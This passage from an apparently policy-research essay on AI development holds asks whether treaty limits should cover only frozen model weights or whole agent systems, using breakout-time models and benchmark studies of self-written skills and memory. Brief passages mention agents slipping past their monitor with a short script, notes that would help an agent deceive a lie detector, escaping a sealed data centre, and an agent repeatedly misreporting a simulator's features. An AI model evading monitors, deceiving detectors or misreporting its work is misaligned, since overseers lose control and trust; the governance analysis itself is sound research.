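Widespread use is reasonable evidence, because many people have connected these models to tools and to one another, and they would probably have found a dangerous combination if one were easy to find. But this experience is limited to the stores that people have built so far. It is weaker evidence of what thousands of copies could build together over several years, and it doesn't cover models that a company has used only internally. The commenter also favoured a complete ban on new models, so the claim does not support running the expert-level AIs of Plan A for years. Measuring how much stores have improved agents requires experiments.

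### Notes and tools as the purpose of the hold

Scher and colleagues want to preserve "economically valuable inference on existing AI models". Plan A goes further and relies on AI workers to do most of the alignment research. Under either plan, a rule that treated every useful script as a breach would be self-defeating. The lie-detection team's code library is one of the main results of its project, and it also makes the next experiment faster.

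This is a good argument against banning accumulation outright, but it doesn't show that all accumulation is safe or that the agents need to keep everything they write. The laboratory could publish its detectors and findings and still delete some of the agents' working notes, losing some speed but keeping the research.

Supporters of the two plans also give this argument different weight. MIRI thinks a plan to solve alignment quickly with AI labour might work, but calls it an irresponsible gamble. It could accept tight restrictions on agents' memory without much harm to its own strategy. The argument matters most to supporters of Plan A, who would run far stronger models and would have more reason to worry about what those models could do with a large store.

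### A limit on one cause of danger

The main objection to the weights rule is that parties adopt a hold because of what AI systems might do, and the rule limits only one of the things that determine this. MIRI's draft contains this tension. Article I forbids developing artificial superintelligence "by any means". The draft defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and an AI as a computational system, including one that learns from experience. If a frozen model and its store together reached that level, the developer would breach Article I without exceeding any limit in Article IV.

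A hold also makes training computation a less informative measure of capability. It is useful for comparing models, since those trained with more computation tend to be more capable. But the figure never changes for a single frozen model, so it does not reflect any capability the system gains over five years.

MIRI's main reason for using a proxy is also weaker here. Nobody can test a new model before it exists, but inspectors can test a frozen model with its store every month. They might still miss a sudden jump, for instance after an agent writes one unusually powerful tool, but they would have more warning than they get before a training run.

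The best reply is that a rule inspectors can enforce is worth more than an exact rule they can't. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. They also cite the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as a precedent. It left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect, and banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which the parties could check.

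Clear limits matter more when the penalties are severe. Under the draft treaty, a party has five days to respond to a concern about its conduct. A confirmed violation could lead to sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. If the limit were on effective capability, a government might accuse a rival on the basis of a disputed test score. Scher and colleagues note that numerical caps prevent disputes over how to interpret vaguer language. A cap on training computation gives both sides a clearer idea of whether they are complying.

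The test ban also shows the limits of such a rule. After the 1963 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground and developing new warheads, and in 1974 they agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons. The treaty was still worth having. A rule that covers only weights could likewise be a sensible first limit, but leave a gap that the parties later have to close.

How urgent that is depends on how capable the permitted models are. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence through inference. They also wrote that once an AI can cause catastrophic harm through inference, or can automate much of AI development, governments must control inference as well as training. Plan A's permitted models would match experts, including experts in AI research,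 so by MIRI's reasoning a rule on weights alone would not be enough for that hold.

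## The view that a hold limits what the whole system can do

The system rule applies a hold's limit to the model, harness, store and computing power together. Most of the evidence for it comes from research on other questions, such as how to compare AI agents fairly or what a ban on new data centres would achieve.

### Six layers of capability

In 2026 a supporter of moratoriums on data centres divided AI capability into six layers and argued that a moratorium would affect only half of what makes an AI system capable.

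| Layer | What it includes | Would a moratorium limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The first training run, on internet-scale data | Yes |
| Post-training | Later training in following instructions and behaving safely | Yes |
| Inference scaling | Longer reasoning and repeated attempts at a question | To some extent |
| Harness | The code that runs the model as an agent | Hardly |
| Context | Prompts, skill files and retrieved material | Hardly |
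| Built environment | Data services, software interfaces and checking tools made for agents | Hardly |

A capability hold would divide the layers differently. Freezing the weights would stop pre-training and post-training, but inference scaling would continue because computing power keeps growing under Plan A. In the lie-detection project, only the store can grow. The team adds to the context layer, and its code library adds a little to the built environment.

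Part of the evidence is that verification can improve results without a better model. If a model solves a problem half the time and a reliable test shows which answers are right, two independent attempts give a 75% chance of at least one correct answer for about twice the compute, and three give 87.5%. Extra attempts add nothing if the model fails at the same problems every time. Engineers built today's compilers, proof checkers and test suites for people, so versions designed for agents could be better. The author also cites early evidence that skill files written by humans raise agents' pass rates by about 16 percentage points. They are less sure about large teams of agents, having tried to set up automated "code factories" with limited success and much chaos.

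The evidence on harnesses is easier to check. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects results from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% with the same harness. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 45.9% to 55.4% in another harness, a gain about twice the spread between the six models. *Position* (2026) reports differences of 20 points or more between harnesses for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line.

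The model still matters a great deal. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in one harness raised the share of programming problems solved from 49.0% to 73.2%. The same survey found that GPT-4o's results ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% across harnesses, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Stronger models may therefore depend less on their harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, partly supports this. With a lenient pass mark, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73), but the pattern disappeared when only full credit counted (+0.16).

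All these figures compare whole harnesses. They show that a score depends on both the model and its harness, but not how much agents could gain by keeping notes.

The six-layer argument's author also gives reasons the gains may be smaller. The largest gains probably come first, so the total might be two to three times the effective capability of a fixed model, rather than ten times. Scarce computing power would slow the search for better prompts and harnesses. Teams of agents may also need smarter models to work well, which a ban on training would block.

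The guess of two to three times has no unit, so it is hard to use in setting a limit. In the earlier invented example, a note raised an agent's success rate from 30% to 78%. That multiplied the success rate by 2.6 but the odds of success by about eight.

The author concludes that governments can hardly regulate the upper layers, because they consist of text files, short programs and ideas, which satellites can't see. This claim is about feasibility and doesn't imply that growth in those layers should count as a breach, nor does the author say it should. They still favour moratoriums and think one would probably make runaway self-improvement by AI much less likely. If anything, the claim weakens the case for the system rule, since parties gain little by forbidding something they can't detect or stop.

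In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) agrees that an agent's capability lies in its scaffolding as much as in its model, and points out that the training thresholds in the EU AI Act and a revoked US executive order did not cover inference. He rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict what models do when they run, and finds that major providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. But this readiness depends on the company cooperating and on users having low to medium ability. None of the twenty is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, which is the case a hold between rival states would have to deal with.

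### From the purpose of a hold to a limit on systems

The argument for the system rule has two premises and a conclusion:

- A hold exists to keep dangerous abilities out of the world until people can handle them.
- Those abilities belong to systems in use, and a model is only one part of such a system.
- The limit in a hold therefore applies to systems.

Most supporters of a hold would accept the premise about its purpose. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that people need enough time at each stage to ensure that the next stage's AIs won't destroy humanity. This reasoning applies whether the next stage comes from a training run or a folder of notes.

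The harness results support the premise that abilities belong to systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes systems as well as models in its definition of frontier AI, on the grounds that inputs are only a proxy for what a system can do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that nobody can judge the danger of misuse from the model alone. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether the link in it leads to a shop or to a page that steals passwords. Their reasoning extends beyond AI systems, though. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs a laboratory and materials, which a limit on AI systems doesn't cover.

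The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. A hold can fail at its purpose without anyone breaching its terms, just as a driver can kill someone while obeying a speed limit meant to prevent deaths. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the level of the system or its use. A supporter of the weights rule could therefore accept both premises and still prefer to limit weights, because inspectors can check them.

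The case for the system rule also depends on the premise that parties should be held responsible for the capability they end up with, however they got it. One reason to accept this premise is that a limit on training alone gives companies an incentive to seek the same capability in other ways. When chip designers could no longer make a single core much faster, they turned to processors with several cores. Similarly, an AI company that can't train a new model would have good reason to spend its money on harnesses and stores.

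### Manuals, compilers and published papers

A rule that ignores what caused a capability gain must also handle gains with ordinary causes. Suppose that on day 30 a human expert gives the lie-detection team a forty-page manual on designing experiments, and the team's success rate on a standard set of tasks rises from 50% to 65%. If the agents had written the same manual, word for word, the gain would be identical, because a frozen model responds to the same text in the same way whoever wrote it.

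The system rule must treat the two manuals alike. A rule that covered only what agents write would also be easy to evade, because an employee could put their own name on the agents' manual. The real difference is volume. An expert might write one manual in a month, while a thousand copies of a model could write thousands, based on results that no person has read. That is a reason to watch agents' writing more closely, but it doesn't make this manual more dangerous.

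A compiler is a program that translates readable code into instructions for a chip. If a new version makes the team's experiments run 20% faster, the agents can test six ideas in the time five used to take. The agents gain this speed without reading anything new, and the same compiler also speeds up software in banks and hospitals.

University researchers might also publish a paper on a better lie detector, and the agents might find the paper through a search. Every agent that can read it may then become slightly more capable, even if the researchers have never used AI.

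If each of these counts as a breach, the laboratory and everyone else who runs an agent will breach the hold on most working days. The parties would have to stop software updates and scientific publishing as well as AI development. Exempting everything people write doesn't help, because the agents' identical copy of the expert's manual would still be forbidden. An exemption for general-purpose tools would cover the compiler, but perhaps also a search engine that greatly improves retrieval.

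Narayanan and Kapoor suggest judging a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Under this test, a hold would allow a compiler that helps security staff as much as it helps the agents they guard against, but not a manual that helps only the agents.

### Counting only measured dangerous ability

A supporter of the system rule can reply that no single addition is a breach. Inspectors would instead measure what the whole system can do in a few dangerous fields, such as escaping from a sealed data centre or automating AI research. The hold fails if, in any of these fields,

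D(model, harness, store, computing power) > L

where D is the measured ability and L is the agreed limit. The laboratory could then adopt the manual, the compiler and the paper without breaching anything, provided that D stayed below L. A ten-line script that let agents slip past their monitor could matter more than all three.

This answers the objection that ordinary work would breach the hold, but the parties still have to choose the fields and the limits, which is hard in a field like lie detection. An agent that gets better at designing lie-detection experiments is probably getting better at other AI research, and notes on when a detector fails would help an agent that wanted to deceive it. Safety work could therefore move the laboratory towards the limit.

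It is also unclear exactly where to set L. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds that current methods are too crude to set precise thresholds for when an ability poses a realistic threat of loss of control. It also finds no consensus on how to treat abilities that compound one another. For example, an agent could stay below separate limits on hacking and persuasion and still be dangerous because it can do both. Carlsmith warns against treating AI capability as a single scale, since narrow or less autonomous systems may bring many benefits without the same risks.

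It is also hard to decide whether an ability is new. Some people in AI safety argue that nobody can put an upper bound on what today's models could do with the right prompts and harness, because developers replace each model before anyone has explored it fully. Others think researchers could estimate this fairly well by extrapolating from trends. A hold would give people years to explore one model. If an agent passed the limit in the third year with the help of a note that would have worked just as well on day 1, the laboratory could say it had only discovered an ability the model always had.

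The system rule has to apply to the system with the notes it currently holds. If it covered everything the model could do with the best possible note, accumulating notes could never add capability, and the parties would have to base their limit on a note that nobody had written.

Even then, the system could pass the limit without the laboratory doing anything, because someone outside it had published a useful paper. Punishing the laboratory for that would be unreasonable. A fairer rule would require the laboratory to bring the system back below the limit, and treat it as a breach only if the laboratory kept running the system above the limit.

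### A lower limit that leaves room for growth

The parties could also set the limit low enough that accumulation wouldn't bring a permitted model up to the dangerous level. If they thought accumulation could triple effective capability on some agreed scale, they would permit only models below a third of that level. This would reduce the amount of useful work models could do during the hold.

This approach could bring the two views closer. Inspectors would check only the weights, as the weights rule requires. The parties would choose which weights to permit by estimating how capable the whole system might become. They would then argue mainly about how large the allowance should be.

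A proposal from September 2026 would set the threshold by *breakout time*, which is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the permitted capabilities to gravely dangerous ones. Gravely dangerous here means AI that can improve itself without human help or carry out attacks with biological weapons. The proposal calls for an estimated breakout time of at least two to three years. Because such estimates are so uncertain, the author wants that margin to be confident that the real figure is at least one year, which would give slow institutions time to react.

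AI also speeds up AI research, so the last fifth of the way to danger should take less time than the fifth before it. A harmless model could therefore still be too close to the dangerous level. The author believes AI is one to two years from full self-improvement, and so would destroy the weights of some existing models.

The threshold can move. In the proposal's example, the parties permit Model 8, which is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and then someone leaks a method that makes AI algorithms 20% more efficient. The authority should then seriously consider ordering the destruction of Model 8 and going back to Model 7. It could also lengthen the breakout time by reducing the number of chips that anyone may hold.

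The model for this view is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Breakout time usually means the time a country needs to produce enough material for one bomb. Iran's breakout time was two to three months before an interim agreement in 2013, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). The 2015 deal limited Iran to 5,060 first-generation centrifuges and 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%. Together, these limits extended its breakout time to about twelve months.

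Estimates of Iran's breakout time depended heavily on assumptions, even though inspectors counted its centrifuges and weighed its uranium. In June 2020 the estimates ranged from three to six months, partly because nobody outside Iran knew how well its advanced centrifuges worked. Estimates of breakout time for AI would probably vary more, because AI capability has no unit of measurement comparable to a kilogram of uranium.

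### How a store would shorten breakout time

The September proposal deals with models, chips and algorithms, and does not discuss accumulated tools, memory or knowledge bases. Extending the proposal to them is a separate step, and the numbers below are invented to show how the calculation would work.

A store can shorten breakout time by already containing some of the work that a breakout team would need to do, and by making the rest of the work faster. If W is the original breakout time in months, a is the number of months of work already in the store, and s is the speed-up on the rest, then

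breakout time = (W − a) / s

Suppose the parties start with a breakout time of 36 months. After two years, a breakout team could find six months' worth of the necessary work in agents' stores and do the rest 1.5 times as fast. The breakout time would then be (36 − 6) / 1.5 = 20 months, which is below the two-year minimum even though no weights have changed. For the breakout time to still be 36 months after two years, it would have had to start at 60 months.

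Notes can't speed up everything. If 12 of the original 36 months were spent waiting for training runs, the breakout time would fall only to 12 + (24 − 6) / 1.5 = 24 months. The effect also depends on what is in the store, since tools for AI research would shorten the breakout time much more than instructions for processing invoices.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a related effect, in which growing computing power shortens the time to respond to cheating. In the model, two countries pause while one is six months behind. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work at the start, but only 5.74 months if it waited until month 24, because it would have more chips by then. The visible gap between the countries would not have changed. With Gan's illustrative costs and benefits, both countries have reason to keep paying for the necessary monitoring only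 while catching up would take at least 6.89 months, which is the case until month 18.9.

Gan also gives an equation for two equally capable countries, and a store fits into it easily. Adding a factor m for how much faster the store makes research gives

window = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd) / m]

Here d is the number of months since the pause began, Δ is the decisive lead in months, and γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, which Gan assumes doubles every year. If a 12-month lead is decisive, the window after one year is 7.0 months without a store (m = 1), just enough for the agreement to last. If stores have made research 1.5 times as fast, the window is 5.0 months, and the agreement is no longer worthwhile for either side.

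Iran's experience shows how knowledge can undermine limits on equipment. After the United States left the nuclear deal, Iran began running advanced centrifuges and learned that it could rely on them. Brewer argues in *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* that removing the machines would not remove this confidence. Restoring a one-year breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb, could therefore require tighter limits than the original ones, such as fewer centrifuges or less uranium. Iran International's *US Officials* reported in 2022 that American officials expected a restored deal to leave Iran with a breakout time of less than a year. An AI system's store of tools and knowledge is easier to delete than scientists' knowledge, but only if people can find every copy.

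Brewer thought Iran would probably refuse tighter limits, and with some reason, because the deal never mentioned the one-year breakout time that American negotiators had used to work out which limits to ask for. Parties to a hold could avoid such a dispute by writing the breakout time and the power to lower the threshold into the agreement. A new compiler or a useful paper would then lead to a revised estimate without anyone having to be accused of cheating.

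Lowering the threshold once might be enough if agents stopped gaining much from their stores after a few months. If the gains continued, the parties would have to keep giving up models they had come to rely on.

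## How much agents gain from the skills and notes they write themselves

Parties to a hold need to know how much stored skills and notes affect a frozen model's performance before they can set an allowance for accumulation or estimate its effect on breakout time. Researchers usually measure this by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the stored material. Their results range from clear losses to gains of more than 20 percentage points. Much depends on who wrote the material and what the writer knew about the results of earlier work.

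### Skills that people supply

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) tested seven combinations of model and harness on 84 tasks in 11 domains. The agents attempted each task with no skills and with skills that human contributors had supplied and reviewers had checked. Five of the seven combinations also attempted the tasks with skills they had written themselves. Over 7,308 runs, the human-supplied skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare and 4.5 in software engineering. With self-written skills, the average pass rate was 1.3 points lower than with no skills.

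In the June version of the benchmark, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison of human-supplied skills to 87 tasks, now in 8 domains, and 18 combinations of model and harness. The average gain was almost the same, at 16.6 points (from 33.9% to 50.5%). Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering.

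Skills seem to help most when a job depends on a specialised procedure that is rare in training data. In one task, agents had to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised their own statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard method and the functions that compute it, the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

These averages probably overstate how much skills help with ordinary work. Contributors had to submit tasks that were much easier with skills, and reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Even after this selection, agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. Sometimes the skill prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked, or a tool that the agent couldn't debug.

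More material didn't reliably help either. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points on average, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. The five tasks with the longest documentation gained 0.7 points.

### Skills that agents write before doing the work

The June version also included a stricter test of self-written skills. An agent read a task, inspected the task's files and wrote skills for it without solving it. In a fresh session, the agent then attempted the task with only those skills. All three combinations tested did worse than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human-supplied skills had raised the same three by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

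Li and colleagues read a small sample of the runs to find out why. Most of the sampled GPT-5.5 and Gemini agents never opened the new skills. In one run, Claude used up its time writing the skill and produced no answer. Agents that did use their own skills sometimes made errors by following them. In a task on measuring vital signs by radar, the agent's script set limits on plausible values that were too loose to catch the agent's own implausible result.

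Neither version of the experiment tests accumulation, because the agent writes the skill before it has tried a method, seen it fail or learned the right answer. It can only write down what the model already knows or can read in the task's files. The lie-detection team's note about the bug from day 12 could not have been written this way, because nobody knew about the bug until an agent ran into it. The result is still a warning that writing things down doesn't add knowledge by itself, and that an agent may trust a mistaken file because it looks like an established procedure.

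### Notes written after the work

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent learned from its own results on the banking tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark where an agent serves a simulated customer. The agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents, and it succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. It attempted 97 tasks in four rounds, starting with an empty memory. After each conversation it wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could look up in later conversations. The baseline was the same agent with the same search over the policy documents but no memory.

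Tablan and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback. In one condition, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after every failure.

With Mistral Large, an open-weight model, the average success rate over the four rounds was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% with verdicts alone and 17.0% with corrections. Corrections also raised the success rate of the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 from 24.8% to 39.7%. Sonnet was not tested with verdicts alone. The improvement appeared between rounds, as one would expect if it came from the store. Mistral with corrections solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, while the agent without memory solved roughly the same number in each round.

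The larger effect of corrections is less surprising given that they contain the answer. Without memory, Mistral never solved 84 of the 97 tasks. It solved 22 of those at least once with corrections, and 5 with verdicts alone. In the corrections condition, the store mainly passed on knowledge that someone outside the system already had, much like the expert's manual in the earlier example. The gain from verdicts alone was 3.9 points (95% interval 0.8 to 7.2), which is closer to what agents could gain by themselves.

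The agent also met the same 97 tasks in every round. Tablan and colleagues argue that it was not just looking up stored answers, because the simulated customer behaved differently each time and the agent had to recognise that a rule applied. That is a fair point, but their data suggest that the rules helped little with other tasks. By the end of the first round, the store held lessons from most of the tasks, yet agents with memory did about as well in that round as those without it. With Mistral, agents with memory had 5 and 9 successes, against 6 without memory; with Sonnet, they had 26, against 22 without. Tablan and colleagues think this is probably because each banking task depends on its own decisive rule.

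All three authors work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once. They have released the data and the test harness, so others can check the result.

Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects in *EvoClawBench*. They used about 100 tasks from office work, data analysis and programming, most of which contain five or more similar sub-problems. After a first attempt at a task, the agent received its grade and a summary of what it had done, and used them to write skills. A fresh session then repeated the task with those skills. The baseline was a direct attempt without skills.

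In a harness called nanobot, MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 91.0% to 94.5%, GPT-5.4 stayed at about 96%, Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 56.5% to 54.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro collapsed from 77.8% to 1.0%. Peng and colleagues attribute most of the declines in their study to the quality and fit of the skills. That can't explain DeepSeek's collapse, because it wrote no skills in this condition. The models also wrote no skills in the study's two other collapses after a first run, both in a second harness, OpenClaw. Something else in the procedure probably failed.

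In the seven combinations that did produce skills, the change ranged from −2.1 to +3.5 points. Each task ran only once per condition, so most of this could be chance. Such comparisons are noisy. In a small control experiment on four tasks, an empty skill file raised the average score by 19.8 points, while skills written before the task raised it by 4.1 and skills from the agent's own first run raised it by 1.5.

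Peng and colleagues also measured the tokens and time agents spent creating skills. In a test on 12 tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, agents with skills used at least as many tokens on the task itself as agents without them, so no amount of reuse would have recovered the tokens spent creating the skills. The agents with skills finished faster, and nine reuses would have saved as much time as the first run and summary took. A laboratory with years of work ahead could easily reuse a skill nine times, but it would need skills that let it do later work better or with fewer tokens.

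### Gains on tasks the agent has not seen

*Memento*, the 2025 system that keeps records of past attempts, offers some evidence that stored experience can help with unfamiliar tasks. It used GPT-4.1 to plan web research and o4-mini to carry out most of it. Each record included a reward marking the attempt as a success or failure. On question sets unlike those that had supplied the records, the agent was 4.7 to 9.6 points more accurate with the records than without them. The language models stayed frozen, although one version of the system trained a small extra network to choose which records to retrieve.

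In *SimSkill*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a larger store and tested it on harder work. Their agent spent about 80 hours over five days exploring SUMO, a road traffic simulator. It set its own tasks, attempted them, and saved what it learned as skills and linked pages of facts. The store grew from 5 skills and 10 pages to 150 skills and 153 pages. Most of this work ran on Claude Opus 5.

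The agent had no answer key. A separate critic agent examined the simulator's output and either accepted the work or sent it back. In a study of traffic lights that predict when vehicles will arrive, the critic rejected the first report because the agent had tested its controller with only one arbitrary setting, a minimum green phase of 8 seconds, which largely determined the result. The agent redesigned the experiment, then saved a lesson about testing a controller's important settings before comparing it with other controllers. In another case, the agent claimed three times that the simulator, SUMO, lacked a feature needed to simulate shared bicycles, and the critic refuted the claim each time. The agent wrote no skill for that task but saved a page on what SUMO can and can't do.

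Liu, Wang and colleagues then froze the store and gave it to three other models, which attempted two sets of 40 new traffic tasks. On the easier set, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 38 tasks with the full system and 34 in an ordinary harness, while Qwen3.7-Max solved 23 and 13. On the harder set, DeepSeek solved 27 with the full system and 19 in the ordinary harness, while Qwen solved 2 and 0. With the full system, GLM-5.2 solved one task fewer on the easier set and the same number on the harder one.

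Some of Qwen's improvement came from the new harness. On the easier set, the researchers also ran the system with parts of the store removed:

| Tasks solved out of 40 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harness | 34 | 13 |
| SimSkill harness, empty store | 34 | 16 |
| With fact pages only | 35 | 19 |
| With skills only | 37 | 20 |
| With both | 38 | 23 |

The store therefore added 4 tasks for DeepSeek (10 points) and 7 for Qwen (17.5 points). With only 40 tasks, either figure could be several points too high or too low. The harder set had no such breakdown, and DeepSeek's gain of eight tasks there may come partly from the harness.

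Claude Opus 5 also judged whether the solutions were correct. Since it had written most of the store, it might have favoured answers that shared its assumptions. A second judge, GLM-5.2, scored DeepSeek's and Qwen's solutions to the harder set, and also gave both models a higher average with the full system. DeepSeek's average rose from 0.891 to 0.940 on a scale from 0 to 1, a smaller gain than the count of solved tasks suggests.

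### Finding the right skill among thousands

In most of these experiments, the store was small or held material closely matched to the test. Agents working for years would have to search a much larger collection. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, gathered 34,198 skills from public repositories and gave agents 84 SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 had these pass rates:

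| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Human-supplied skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% |
| The same skills, with a free choice of what to load | 51.2% |
| The same skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| A search over the whole collection, including the right skills | 40.1% |
| A search over the collection without the right skills | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

The gain from skills shrank from 20 points to 3. In the last search condition, the weaker Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 scored 2.0 and 0.8 points lower than with no skills. Even when the right skills were already in its workspace, Claude loaded all of them in only 49% of runs when it could choose freely. Searching added a further loss, since the best search method placed only 65.5% of the right skills among its top five results.

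Liu, Ji and colleagues recovered some of the loss by letting the agent refine the skills it found. The agent read the retrieved skills, attempted the task, judged its attempt without seeing the answer, and wrote a new set of skills for a fresh attempt. In one programming task, it combined advice from two skills, neither of which was enough alone. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 57.7% of tasks without skills, 61.4% with retrieved skills and 65.5% with refined ones.

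This gain of 7.8 points is well below the reported differences of 20 points or more between harnesses running the same model on Terminal-Bench. Part of the gain may come from the extra attempt, because the agent without skills had no chance to explore the task first. A method that uses less compute, in which the agent improved each skill without seeing the task, reached 63.3%, only 1.9 points above plain retrieval. This method is closer to how agents would maintain a store of skills for future work.

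On SkillsBench, refinement raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the right skills. Without them, the pass rate went from 38.4% to 37.9%. Liu, Ji and colleagues conclude that refinement multiplies the value of existing skills and does little to generate new knowledge. The agents in this study did not build the collection from their own work, so the result doesn't rule out that agents can learn this way, but it suggests that reorganising a large store would not replace new experiments.

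### Whether the gain belongs to the store or its author

If a store helps only the model that wrote it, deleting or replacing that model would remove most of the gain. Tablan and colleagues tested whether stores help other models by letting each model read, but not add to, the other's store from their corrections condition.

The fairest comparison is with each model's last round using its own store, because the averages over four rounds include the first, when the store was almost empty:

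| Reader | No memory | Own store, last round | Other model's finished store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 23.7% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 49.5% | 31.4% |

Sonnet and Mistral each improved when using the other's notes, so a large part of the gain comes from the notes themselves. Mistral did at least as well with Sonnet's notes as with its own. The model using the notes also matters, since Sonnet still solved far more tasks than Mistral when both used Sonnet's notes.

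Sonnet's notes helped Mistral mainly because they covered more tasks. Sonnet had solved 49 tasks while building its store that Mistral had never solved without memory. Only 7 tasks were the reverse, solved by Mistral while building its store but never by Sonnet without memory. In both groups, the model reading the other's notes succeeded in about 31% of its attempts, although 7 tasks are too few for a reliable estimate. But Tablan and colleagues cite earlier research in which one model's memory made another perform worse than its baseline, because the memory contained the first model's habits as well as useful facts.

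Mistral with Sonnet's notes scored slightly higher than Sonnet without notes. This matters for the proposal to let an authority order the destruction of Model 8 and a return to Model 7. If Model 8's notes were kept, Model 7 could use them to gain part of Model 8's advantage, at least on work that Model 8 had already done. The order would therefore have to specify what happens to the notes.

The SimSkill store also helped models that had not written it, but the experiment does not show whether Opus 5, which wrote it, would have gained too. Opus 5 is probably stronger than the models that used the store. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, passed 45.7% of SkillsBench tasks without skills, compared with 26.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the same harness. The SimSkill result may therefore reflect weaker models benefiting from a stronger model's notes more than a model improving through its own experience.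 Running Opus 5 on the new tasks with and without the store would help settle this.

### Why some stores help and others do not

The studies of experience differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Model using the store | Feedback | Baseline | Gain in points | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablan and colleagues | Mistral Large | Success or failure | Policy search, no memory | 3.9 | Same tasks again |
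| Tablan and colleagues | Mistral Large; Claude Sonnet 5 | Correct actions after a failure | Policy search, no memory | 10.6; 14.9 | Same tasks again |
| Peng and colleagues | Five models, two harnesses | Grade and summary of the first run | Direct attempt, no skills | −2.1 to 3.5, where the agent wrote skills | Same tasks again |
| *Memento* | GPT-4.1 with o4-mini | Success or failure | No stored cases | 4.7 to 9.6 | Different question sets |
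| Liu, Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro; Qwen3.7-Max | Critic checking simulator output | Same harness, empty store | 10; 17.5 | New traffic tasks |

The clearest evidence on feedback comes from the banking experiment. With the model, tasks and memory system unchanged, Mistral gained 3.9 points when it received only verdicts and 10.6 when it also received corrections. But good feedback isn't sufficient. The agents in EvoClawBench saw their grades and still gained little. GPT-5.4 already scored 96%, so it had almost no room to improve, but Qwen3.6-Plus had plenty of room and did slightly worse.

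Human involvement also made a large difference on SkillsBench, where the same three combinations gained about 20 points from human-supplied skills and lost about 10 from skills they wrote themselves. People both checked the text and contributed knowledge the models lacked, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects, so having people approve agents' notes might help much less than having experts write some.

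The banking agents' first round and the Memento-Skills results suggest that notes are more useful when tasks are similar. The new SimSkill tasks differed from the practice tasks but used the same simulator, so a lesson about a simulator command could apply to many of them.

The effect of model strength is less clear. Claude Opus 4.6 handled irrelevant skills better than the two weaker models, and in pilot runs of SimSkill a weaker Claude model sometimes stopped before the critic had checked its work. But stronger models don't always gain more from skills. In the harness that SkillsBench used most, the weakest model gained the least from human-supplied skills, at 4.1 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8.4 and the less capable GLM 5.1 gained 25.7. This may be because stronger models are better at using skills but also need them less.

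Which model gained more from corrections depends on the measure. Sonnet gained more percentage points, but corrections multiplied Mistral's success rate by 2.6 and Sonnet's by 1.6. They multiplied the odds of success by about 3.0 for Mistral and 2.0 for Sonnet. Mistral's result fits the earlier guess of a two- to threefold gain in effective capability but does not confirm it, because much of Mistral's gain consisted of correct answers supplied from outside.

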